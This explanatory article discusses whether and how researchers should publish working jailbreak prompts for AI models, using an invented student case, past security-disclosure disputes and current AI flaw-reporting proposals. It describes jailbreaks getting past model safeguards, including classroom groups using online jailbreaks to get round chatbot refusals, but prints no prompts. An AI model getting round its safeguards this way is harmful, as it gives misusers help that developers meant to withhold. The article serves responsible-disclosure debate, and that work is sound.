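# Publication of working AI misuse prompts in theses, preprints and university repositories

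## How a working misuse prompt gets published in a thesis or preprint

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Researchers and students test these refusals, and some publish the exact text that made a model give help its developer meant it to withhold. This text is a working misuse prompt, which anyone can copy and use. It can appear in the appendix of a master's thesis, in a preprint (a paper posted online before or without peer review) or in a public folder of code, and the model's developer may not know about it.

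### Jailbreaks and how developers respond to them

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training that teaches the model to refuse or a separate system that screens requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Ben Hayum calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A non-universal one works for only one prompt or a few. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a slightly broader definition, in which a prompt is universal if it unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, even if all of it is hacking. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unblock some specific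 behaviour, and minor ones only draw out answers that the safeguards were blocking as a precaution.

The range of questions a prompt works on matters more to the decision to print it than the answer it produced. Even if an author blacks out a dangerous answer, a reader can still use a universal prompt with their own question.

A company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns about it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* by Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who work at the research programme MATS and the safety non-profit FAR.AI. One remedy is to collect examples of the attack and retrain the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, notes that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it. The exact prompt that makes a misuser's work easy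 is therefore also what the developer would most like to have. The panel describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, since attackers keep finding new prompts after each fix.

A developer can also change the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. When researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks suspect ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The company described the finding as minor, saying weaker models could do the same work, but the finding had led the US government to impose export controls that took the model offline for more than two weeks.

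Companies also watch users for suspicious behaviour and ban accounts that break their terms, as The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes stricter limits for accounts the company rates as higher risk, and repeat tests to make sure that old jailbreaks stay blocked. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and defends this policy in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

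Nearly all of this assumes that the model runs on machines the developer controls. But anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it answers, and run a copy. The developer can release an improved version but cannot make anyone install it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can roll back the copies already in use. A prompt that works on a downloaded copy will work on that copy for as long as someone keeps it.

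A skilled person can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model by retraining it, so a printed prompt hardly matters to them. The panel expects many users to lack the skill or the incentive to do this, and a printed prompt most helps those who have the incentive but not the skill.

### From a first test to a search result

Librarians call research published outside journals and reviewed proceedings grey literature, such as theses, student reports, preprints and technical reports. Lena, a student invented for this example, is writing a master's thesis on how well three chatbots refuse dangerous requests. Two are commercial services, and the third is an open-weight model she runs on a university computer. After some weeks, she has a prompt that gets all three to comply with a wide range of these requests.

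On the commercial services, the developers may detect Lena's tests through their monitoring and may even close her account. But they would learn much less from an alarm about one account than from a report by Lena. Nobody outside the department sees the tests she runs on the university computer. Her supervisor sees the prompt at their weekly meetings and asks the usual questions, such as whether she ran enough trials and compared the models fairly.

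Lena puts the full prompts in an appendix so that someone else can repeat her tests. Her supervisor and a second examiner read the thesis and grade it as academic work. Neither has to ask whether the prompts still work when she submits it, or whether anyone has told the developers about them.

The thesis then goes to the institutional repository, the university's online archive of work by its staff and students, and this step does include checks. The University of Siegen's *Bachelor and master theses* requires the supervisor's recommendation and the examination office's approval for publication, and its checklist covers embedded fonts and the removal of personal data. Under the University of Twente's *Publication bachelor/master thesis*, supervisors confirm that they are the first supervisor and that the catalogue details are correct, and indicate whether those details can be made public.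 Under the University of Glasgow's *Information for College staff*, when a thesis arrives on a disc or memory stick, staff check that the files are PDFs and look complete. *Welcome to Submission Page*, the checklist for Theseus, a repository shared by Finnish universities of applied sciences, covers file format, copyright and the consent of any partners.

The University of Dundee's *Research theses* is more relevant. Dundee treats depositing a thesis in a repository as publishing it, unlike submitting it for examination, and therefore requires authors to remove sensitive material. Its examples are personal data, confidential data and commercially sensitive information, and Lena's prompt is none of these. The *Thesis Availability Policy* of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand is broader, and its definition of a "sensitive thesis" includes one with material contrary to public safety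 or national security. That could cover a jailbreak, provided someone recognises that the appendix contains one.

Universities often make theses public by default. TU Delft Library's *How to upload your student thesis* tells students to keep the public setting and to use an embargo only when absolutely necessary. During an embargo, the repository lists the thesis without releasing its text. LUT Academic Library explains that theses from Finnish universities of applied sciences become public as soon as the university approves them, though some are accessible only on request. These few examples don't represent all universities, and a careful supervisor may ask questions that a checklist doesn't include.

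Next, Lena and her supervisor cut the thesis down to a paper and post it on arXiv, a large preprint server. Moderators look over submissions, but arXiv does not require peer review, and any conference that might have questioned the paper under its ethics rules will see it only afterwards. The same week, so that others can rerun the experiment, she uploads her scripts and a file of prompts to GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone with an account can post without asking permission.

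Search engines also index theses in repositories. Queen Mary University of London warns students that anyone can find the theses in its repository this way, so they must clear copyright and remove confidential information. Anyone online can now find Lena's thesis, but nobody has asked these potential readers to check it.

If Lena has second thoughts a month later, she can no longer delete her paper from arXiv. An author can delete a submission only before arXiv announces it. After that, according to *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal only adds a new version with a notice, and the full text of earlier versions stays available. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) rules out removal except in extraordinary circumstances. Research Square does not remove posted preprints, and according to its help page *Can I withdraw or remove my preprint from the platform?*, indexing services such as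 Google Scholar also create a permanent presence. Lena would have done better with the Open Science Framework, where, according to *Withdrawing a Preprint*, a withdrawal removes the content and leaves basic details such as the title and authors.

Servers have such rules for a decent reason, to keep the scientific record intact. But even a server that deletes the text cannot remove copies that other people have made. *WithdrarXiv* (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, made for studying retractions. Someone who wanted to misuse withdrawn papers could collect them in the same way.

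### What "unmanaged" means

Lena's tests on the two commercial services went against the developers' usage policies, which, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, do not allow people to probe for harmful outputs. In publishing, she followed every rule she was given. The publication of her prompt is still unmanaged, meaning that nothing along the route required anyone to tell the affected developers, nobody agreed a release date or graded how dangerous the prompt was, and copies will survive if she withdraws it. "Unmanaged" describes what the route requires of authors, many of whom are careful and can still choose to contact developers or agree a date.

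By comparison, one jailbreak report went through CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has accepted reports of software flaws and arranged fixes with vendors since 1988. The public notice, written by Christopher Cullen, credits the two people who reported the jailbreaks and lists companies with dates. The Chinese developer DeepSeek received notice on 6 March 2025. In a statement dated 27 March, it classed the matter as a traditional jailbreak and denied that any real information had leaked. Affected vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The process did not produce full agreement, but it left a record of who knew what and when, which Lena's appendix does not.

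Grading is probably the hardest of these steps to put in place. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. The draft scale it has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, across how many tasks, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Publishing a prompt therefore changes its score even if the model stays the same, because a prompt that only Lena knew becomes easy to obtain once it is in a searchable thesis. CNAS proposes a similar measure, which counts an openly published prompt as having spread further than an openly published technique.

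### Four things a paper can release

Much of the argument about publication concerns how much detail the author releases. The least detailed option is to report a general finding, such as that a certain model gave forbidden help in most trials. An author can also describe how the jailbreak works, so that a competent reader could rebuild it with some effort. Exact prompts save the reader that effort, and working code saves even more because it can send hundreds of prompts to a model, vary them and sort the answers. The added detail also helps honest readers, though not all of them need it. A policymaker may need only the finding, but a researcher who wants to check Lena's success rate will want her prompts and perhaps her code.

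Authors can publish their findings without the working prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a preprint that tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI over several turns of conversation, reports its findings and the general categories of approach that succeeded. The author left the exact prompts out of the paper and its code repository, reasoning that they could help misusers without a matching benefit to research, but other researchers can request them. The author told no vendor before publication, reasoning that the approaches were already widely known and exposed no new technical flaw. That may well be right, but publication was still unmanaged, because the author alone made the judgement.

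In an early student example from 2023, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had non-scientists investigate whether chatbots would help someone without expertise to cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, describe three groups of three to four people, each with one hour and one computer to question GPT-4 and various other chatbots. Participants with graduate training in the sciences did not join the groups. Each group then reported what it had learned and how much prompting that had taken, and the paper is based on these reports. The chatbots answered most questions freely. Two groups met occasional refusals and got round them with jailbreaks already available online, and the third met none.

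Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. Their exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It can't show how much the chatbots added, because it had no comparison group using only search engines and participants could use search engines on their own devices. They describe it as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records.

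They published the general finding, a summary of the chatbots' advice and a brief account of how the students overcame refusals, including a little of the wording. They printed no transcripts and do not mention notifying the chatbots' developers. They say they went ahead because the results seemed worrying enough to warrant publication, and the risk seemed tolerable because the pathogens in question were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one. That judgement of the risk is about biology, and their stated reasons do not address whether to report or print the jailbreaks.

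### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have counted the theses or preprints that print working misuse prompts. The closest thing to a count is *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), an audit of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that carry out penetration tests (trial attacks on computer systems). Public code accompanied 21 of the papers (39%), and another 6 (11%) printed attack prompts without the full code. Four stated that code was being withheld for security reasons or given only to approved applicants. The remaining 23 did not mention release.

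Half of the papers, then, published something directly usable. That figure shouldn't be applied to cases like Lena's, because an offensive prompt in this field may simply tell an agent to attack a test machine, without having to bypass a safeguard. Only nine of the 54 papers reported intentionally bypassing a model's safeguards. The sample also provides no evidence about student theses, because Happe and Cito searched a database for articles, conference papers and book chapters, then added papers that cite two early works in the field, keeping only peer-reviewed work and preprints. It therefore can't show whether university repositories hold a few working misuse prompts or many.

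### Four views on what the author should do

Some people think Lena did the right thing. Others think she should have acted differently, but they disagree on how. Some say she should publish in full, including the prompts, because other researchers cannot check or defend against what they cannot see. Others favour coordinated disclosure, in which she would tell the affected developers first and publish after a fix or an agreed date. A third group would publish the paper but share the prompts only with people who apply and are approved. A fourth group thinks she should report to the developers' own programmes, including bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws within a stated scope, and publish only what their terms allow.

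## The case for publishing in full

Printing the prompts in Lena's thesis would help other researchers check how often three chatbots gave her forbidden help. Suppose she got such help in 80 of 100 trials but described her prompt only in general terms. A second researcher writes a similar prompt and succeeds only 15 times. Lena may have graded the answers too generously, her wording may have been better, or the developer may have changed the model since. With the exact text, the second researcher could at least rule out wording as the cause of the difference.

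This kind of check works best on the open-weight model, because downloaded copies do not change. On a commercial service, a failed attempt to reproduce Lena's figure is only weak evidence against it, since the developer may have updated the safeguards. The replication argument is therefore strongest for the open-weight model, which is also where a published prompt can do harm for longest.

Supporters of full publication also want the public to know that the refusals are unreliable, and they expect a developer to act faster on a published flaw than on one reported by private email. They add that if a company could make a university remove Lena's appendix, companies would be choosing what people may read about their products. Computer security researchers made these arguments well before chatbots, and the closest precedent is also a master's thesis.

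### The Cambridge thesis on bank cards

In 2009 Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer, Ross Anderson and Mike Bond, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, found that a thief could pay with a stolen chip-and-PIN card by placing some electronics between the card and the shop's terminal and typing any PIN. They warned the banking industry in early December 2009 and published about two months later, according to Bentham's Gaze's *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?* (2015). A University of Cambridge Q&A page records no industry response except press releases. The UK Cards Association, the banks' trade body, said publicly that such a complicated method "will never present a real threat to our customers' cards".

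Bank customers had good reason to want the flaw published. Anderson announced it in *Chip and PIN is broken*, a post on his group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, and wrote that banks were refusing refunds to people who reported purchases on stolen cards. Receipts from the attack read "Verified by PIN", which made the customer look careless or dishonest. After publication, these customers could point their bank to the flaw as another possible explanation.

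Omar Choudary, a master's student in the same laboratory, then built a card-sized device that sits between card and terminal. Its main purpose was to protect cardholders by showing them the real amount of a payment in case a tampered terminal displayed a different one, but it could also carry out the no-PIN attack. *The smart card detective* (Choudary, 2012), the technical-report version of his thesis, put the device's cost at around £100, or less than £20 for an industrial version. Choudary linked to the thesis in an October 2010 Light Blue Touchpaper post, *The Smart Card Detective*, and released the software and circuit plans so that others could find and fix further problems. He also noted that critics had called the attack hard to set up, and that he had often proved them wrong with his device.

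In December 2010 Melanie Johnson, who chaired the UK Cards Association, asked the university to take the thesis offline. iTnews' *Bank lobby warns Cambridge over IT security thesis* quotes the association calling it a "blueprint for building a device" to exploit the flaw. Johnson said the thesis overstepped responsible disclosure, the custom of giving the owner of a flawed system time to repair it before publishing. Fearn's *Scholars chip in with a defence of freedom* (2011) reports that she feared nuisance attacks and thought organised criminals might develop the material further. But her main concern was that the university had ever considered such research suitable for publication. PCR's *Refuses to remove student's no-pin card flaw research* (2010) adds that the association wanted "comfort" about future disclosures.

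Anderson refused. He replied that the thesis was lawful and already public, and that the association was wrong to think Cambridge would censor a student because a powerful interest found the work inconvenient. He described the university as a self-governing community of scholars that had not published the thesis, and said the association should have asked Choudary if it wanted the thesis taken offline. Anderson then authorised the laboratory to issue it as a technical report, which would make it easier to cite and keep it on the website permanently. Johnson had also complained that the work might undermine public confidence in card payments. Anderson answered that confidence would come from banks admitting weaknesses and fixing them.

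Johnson had a point about the level of detail. The original demonstration used a laptop, a card reader and a development board. Choudary put the same capability into a cheap hand-held device and published the plans, which is closer to releasing working code than to reporting a finding. Anderson could reply that the thesis did not take the banks by surprise, because they had known about the flaw for a year and the attack had been in print since February.

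### What the banks fixed, and what criminals did

By Christmas 2010 the attack no longer worked on Barclays cards at Barclays merchants, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *A Merry Christmas to all Bankers*. The Register's *Cambridge boffins rebuff banking industry take down request* reported that no other bank had responded. Anderson credited the February paper with motivating the improvement. That's plausible, but Barclays had also received the private warning, and the timing alone doesn't show which led to the change.

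The repair did not last. Anderson (2011), in *Responsible disclosure and academic freedom*, a second letter to Johnson, called it a partial fix and said his group had since found the attack working again, even with a Barclays card in a Barclays terminal. Anderson was hardly a neutral witness by then, but he said the BBC had filmed such a purchase the month before. A full repair may also have been difficult. One reply under Light Blue Touchpaper's announcement, signed Mike and presumably by Bond, describes a simple cross-check that should reveal the attack, but adds that it had proved harder to implement than people hoped. The one partial repair in the first year therefore gives the pressure argument some support, though less than its supporters might hope.

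Meanwhile, criminals had started using the attack. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) examined forged cards from a fraud uncovered in 2011 and identified the method as the one published in 2010. The gang had fitted two chips into a single card. Finextra's *Researchers reveal chip and PIN hack* reports that the gang took around €600,000 in 7,000 transactions with 40 cards.

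The association had said criminals would never manage the attack, but they did so within about 15 months of the paper. Opponents of publication can argue that the paper showed them how. Supporters can argue that the banks had had even longer to fix the flaw, and that criminals who could build such a card might have found it themselves. The fraud does not count specifically against Choudary, because Ferradi and colleagues trace the attack to the earlier paper and the forged cards differed in design from Choudary's device.

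### Two cases that reached court

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) in Boston had already gone to court over similar work. Three undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, had found weaknesses in its tickets and cards. They planned to present them at the DEFCON security conference on 10 August 2008 and advertised "free subway rides for life". According to Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), the students met MBTA staff that week and agreed to supply a three-page summary of the flaws, but not their slides. The MBTA sued on 8 August. The next day Judge Douglas Woodlock forbade the students to release information that would materially help anyone attack the fare system.

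The order was still in force when the date of the talk passed. On 19 August Judge George O'Toole lifted it and refused the MBTA's request for five months to upgrade the system. The MBTA had relied on a computer-crime statute that covers the "transmission" of harmful code or information. O'Toole thought that a talk about security probably did not count as such a transmission, and that the MBTA had not sufficiently established its possible loss of revenue. He did not rely on the constitutional right to free speech. In October the two sides agreed to dismiss the claims against the students, and by December they were working together on the system's security. The MBTA had meanwhile put the students' slides into a public court filing.

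The English case lasted much longer. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car from starting without an authorised key. According to their paper, as quoted by the Dutch law firm SOLV, they notified the manufacturer in November 2012. Bitdefender (2015) reports that Volkswagen, which used the system, learned of the work only in May 2013, three months before the conference. Volkswagen asked for cuts to the paper, and the researchers refused.

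In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order pending trial. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* recounts that he recognised the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. He was also troubled that the researchers had extracted the secret algorithm from software sold online. The digital-rights group EFF quotes him as calling the software's origin "clearly murky" while conceding that the case against the researchers was not very strong. EFF objects that the court had no evidence of how the software was developed, and that the researchers had given the chip system's vendor nine months' notice.

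Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) first withdrew *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, then presented it on 12 August 2015. King and Henderson announced its publication two years after the withdrawal, in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*. According to Bitdefender, the published version left out one sentence.

An author in Lena's position can't rely much on either case for legal protection. O'Toole's decision depended on the wording of an American statute, and Birss's on confidential information and where it came from. Neither judge decided how much detail a researcher may publish about a dangerous flaw. The Next Web (2015) argues that the injunction made the cars no safer, because no simple update could replace the weak cryptography. A two-year delay in publication is more useful when someone can repair the flaw in that time.

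The missing sentence is also relevant to Lena's appendix. If cutting that one sentence was enough, the researchers could perhaps have done so in 2013 and avoided a two-year delay. The computer scientist Ed Felten doubted that such cuts are minor. Replying to a reader under his Princeton CITP post, *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*, he reasoned that a passage must carry important meaning if removing it could prevent the harm. In the post itself, he argued that the main value of such a paper is its diagnosis of what went wrong and why. That is a good reason to publish an algorithm containing the mistake but a weaker one to print a jailbreak, because the text of a prompt shows that a safeguard failed without explaining why. Lena's analysis would have to explain the failure, and she can publish it without the prompt.

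### Which arguments carry over to a prompt

Anderson's argument about who should decide what gets published applies here almost unchanged. An AI company embarrassed by research is no more impartial than a bank, and Lena's university could refuse a takedown request for the same reasons (unless she had signed a non-disclosure agreement, which would give the company a contractual say). But Lena can insist on her right to print the prompts and still choose to leave them out. The MIT students chose to withhold a key detail, and nobody would say they had censored themselves on the MBTA's behalf.

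The argument that publication warns users is weaker for AI misuse prompts than for the no-PIN attack. Cardholders were the victims of that attack, and they could use the news in a dispute with their bank. With a working misuse prompt, the chatbot's user does the harm, and the victims may never have opened a chatbot. A school or business choosing a model benefits from knowing that its refusals fail, but Lena's success rates are enough to show that without the prompts.

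The larger difference is how much work an attacker has to do. To use Choudary's plans, a thief had to build the device, steal a card, and get to a shop before the owner cancelled it. A reader of Lena's appendix only has to copy some text, and many readers can do so on the same evening without leaving home. Anderson could defend publishing a blueprint partly because using one takes further work, but using Lena's prompt takes almost none.

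The comparison partly supports publication, though. Anderson described hundreds of card issuers that had each got the necessary checks wrong, so a complete repair depended on all of them. By contrast, the developer of a commercial chatbot can block a prompt for every customer at once. Open-weight models are more like the Megamos cars, which were already on the road with the flaw built in, except that a car maker can recall its cars and a model's developer cannot recall published weights.

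Anderson's other arguments depend on the earlier report. Because his colleagues had told the banks a year before, he could say that the thesis disclosed nothing new to them and blame them for not acting sooner. Lena has told nobody, so she can't make either argument about the developers of her chatbots. If she reported the prompt and a developer dismissed it as impractical, she would be in much the same position as the Cambridge group in 2010, and the case for a public demonstration would be far stronger. Even then she might not need to print the text, since the Cambridge group made its point to the public by paying with journalists' cards on television.

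Anderson never opposed warning the owner of a system first. His 2011 letter complained that Johnson wanted to redefine responsible disclosure to mean telling the vendor and never publishing. He announced that his group would stop reporting to her association and instead report to the European Central Bank, national regulators such as the US Federal Reserve, and people it trusted inside the banks. The Cambridge case therefore offers good support for publishing in full after a warning, but very little for doing so without one.

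### Prompts built from public techniques

Some authors would argue, as the ADVERSA preprint does, that a warning is pointless when the techniques are already public. This argument has some force, since reprinting one of the jailbreaks that the MIT classroom groups found online would have added little to anyone's abilities.

The same argument came up in the Boston case, but it did not persuade Judge Woodlock. In Open Casebook's *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008), the students' lawyer, Jennifer Granick, told him that the techniques in the talk were widely known and that the new part was the discovery that they worked on Boston's paper tickets. The students were withholding the method of computing a checksum, a number that reveals whether someone has altered a ticket, and Granick said that nobody could forge a ticket without that method. Woodlock summed up her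 position as "nothing new except what's new and what's new isn't new". He said that if everything was known there was no need for the talk, and if something was new it would help attackers.

That remark was clever but not quite fair, because known techniques can produce a new finding when someone tries them on a particular system, and researchers often publish such findings. Granick could consistently say that the finding was worth presenting and that the talk would not enable a forgery, because the students had left out the checksum. An author who prints a working prompt publishes the means of misuse along with the finding.

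The MBTA's lawyer, Ieuan Mahony, made the more useful objection that the slides mapped out the data on a ticket and so would save an attacker the time needed to work it out. Judge Woodlock agreed that even incremental information could make a crime easier. Judge O'Toole later lifted the order, but mainly because of what the statute covered, and he did not find that assembling public information is harmless.

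Parts of the bank-card attack were also already public. In a comment under Light Blue Touchpaper's announcement, a lecturer wrote that he had taught undergraduates for three years that such an attack was possible, using slides anyone could read. The Cambridge team replied that people had known it worked when the terminal was offline, and that they had discovered it also worked when the bank checked the payment. Banks did not fix the flaw during those three years. Barclays began to fix it, and a gang began to exploit it, only after someone had put the parts together and shown that the attack worked.

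Anyone arguing that a prompt adds nothing new should therefore estimate how long a reader would need to rebuild it from published material. If that would take an afternoon, printing the prompt makes little difference to misusers, but it also saves honest researchers only an afternoon. Lena needed some weeks to find hers, so her appendix would save a misuser roughly that long.

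## The case for telling developers first

If Lena had sent her prompt to the developers before posting it, the two that run commercial chatbots could have blocked it before anyone copied it from her appendix. This is the main argument for coordinated disclosure, which people who find flaws in ordinary software have practised for decades.

A company that is told first may try to stop anyone else from finding out, which is roughly what Anderson accused the UK Cards Association of wanting. Many software researchers therefore set a date on which they will publish even if the company has done nothing. When the flaw is a prompt, that deadline also causes most of the problems, because the prompt may still work when it is published.

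### From private report to public advisory

The process starts with a private report that lets the developer reproduce the finding. Lena would send the full prompt, the requests she tried it on, and how often it worked. She would also say which version of each model she tested and how she accessed it, for example through the company's website or inside another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a reporting tool of that name, found that developers need these details to fix a flaw, but that most reporting forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name.

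The developer acknowledges the report, so Lena knows that someone has it, and then triages it, which means checking that the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and finding someone who can fix it. Everyone who knows the details keeps them private until the fix is ready. This period is called a disclosure embargo and is separate from any embargo on a thesis. The two sides agree on a publication date, then publish an advisory that describes the flaw, names the affected products and credits the person who found it.

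The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and revised in 2018, covers how a company should receive reports and publish advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair in between. Both are meant for companies rather than students, and ISO/IEC 29147 sets no fixed number of days before publication.

A reporter who gets no answer, or can't work out whom to write to, can ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, part of the centre's job when it opened in 1988 was to be a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff first try to verify a report and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they contact the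 vendor and plan to publish a notice 45 days after their first contact attempt, or on another date they negotiate with the reporter. They can also turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day rule in October 2000, saying it would publish flaws after that period whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the rule because, in the centre's experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to get them published often feel they must go public themselves to force a repair. Staff shorten the period for especially serious threats and lengthen it when a repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. They also post vendors' statements that contradict their own assessment, as they did with DeepSeek's denial in the 2025 notice on jailbreaks. That notice shows that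 the centre will handle at least some reports about prompts.

### Why researchers set a deadline

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known deadline. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team calls that older arrangement coordinated disclosure and contrasts it with its own. Both begin with a private report but differ in who controls the publication date.

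Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, a vendor has 90 days to patch a flaw. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If no patch is ready by day 90, the team publishes then, unless the vendor can finish within 14 more days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

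Vendors mostly meet the 90-day deadline. Between February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, updated on 3 November 2026, lists fixes from this year that took between 0 and 101 days, and all but three took 90 days or less. Six other flaws had passed their deadline unfixed.

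These numbers show that software companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but they are weaker evidence that the deadline made companies faster. The team reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, but the vendor may have had other reasons to improve. The team also understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from making other reporters wait longer. A master's student also lacks Google's influence, so companies may not respond as quickly to a student's report.

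Lena also can't use Project Zero's answer to the most natural objection, that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The team argues that it hardly does, because a typical report reveals only one of the flaws an attacker needs to combine, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. The team adds that attackers who do use public flaws prefer those that need only a little extra work. A working misuse prompt needs no extra work, so if Lena followed the software convention and day 90 arrived without a fix, she would be publishing the equivalent of a finished attack.

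A student can put pressure on a developer without publishing the working prompt, by publishing her result and the date she reported it. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw. It names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but withholds anything that would materially help someone find the flaw (Willis, 2025). A student could post a similar notice on a department web page.

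The usual reasons for releasing the details after a fix are weaker too, at least for commercial chatbots. Project Zero points out that attackers can quickly work out what a vendor repaired by studying the patch, so withholding the details mainly keeps them from defenders. Outsiders can't study a change to a hosted chatbot that way, although they can keep trying prompts on it. Customers also have nothing to install, so the 30-day wait does little. An author could fairly publish an account of the finding as soon as the fix works, but would still have less reason than a software researcher to print the exact attack.

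### Adapting the process to AI

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) was an early attempt to redesign the disclosure process. It defines a "flaw" as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, including biased answers as well as security problems. Developers would describe that purpose and those limits in more detail when they release a model, and later add common uses they had not foreseen. Software would help to reproduce reports automatically, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Without the panel, a developer could dismiss almost any single bad answer as a normal error.

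Organisers tried the idea at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the 2024 DEF CON security conference. Participants received documents stating what the model was for, wrote reports with statistical support, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues write in the FLARE-AI paper that the event showed structured outside testing is feasible on a large scale. Outside such an event, though, a company that has not agreed to take part has no reason to accept a panel's decision.

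*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) moved the discussion from single models to the whole industry. It proposed a standard report form with rules for researchers, and broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith testing. It also proposed shared infrastructure for passing reports on, because many jailbreaks work on several companies' systems. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) described this infrastructure as a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive a single report and send it to everyone affected.

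The British government has mostly approached the problem from the developer's side. In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far software practice can help with AI safeguards. It covers two kinds of scheme, which Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* lists as Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. A developer should have mature security management before starting either, because otherwise it may mishandle the reports it invites.

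Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists other principles. Developers should define a programme's scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before opening it, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. This advice is sensible for a company setting up a programme, but it doesn't help a student if the chatbot's developer doesn't have one. The two agencies also left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models and how to judge severity.

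In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave went further and proposed an independent clearing house. It would take reports all year, grade them on one scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. They would all work under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. Afterwards the clearing house would help the researcher publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund the companies support, and release statistics on how long each model took to fix.

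Until such a body exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, keep reporting channels open all year, share jailbreak data with one another and narrow their non-disclosure agreements. The narrower agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but the researcher could describe the work at a high level once the fix was in place or a reasonable time had passed. In software, by contrast, coordinated disclosure normally ends with the technical details being made public. Someone can therefore support coordinated disclosure for AI and still think Lena should never print her prompt.

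### FLARE-AI

The website FLARE-AI is the nearest thing to a working version of these proposals. Its own page describes it as an open-source tool for sending standardised flaw reports to organisations across the field. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations separately might spend a day or more filling in forms. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed for the tool each had between 7 and 53 fields, and many AI researchers did not know that the developers' own channels existed.

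A reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site gives guidance on which authorities to contact and does not accept the report, since even holding the evidence may be a crime. Other reporters fill in at least six fields and up to about 30. The site then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download and send to chosen recipients. It does not keep reports on a central server by default, since a collection of unfixed flaws would be worth stealing.

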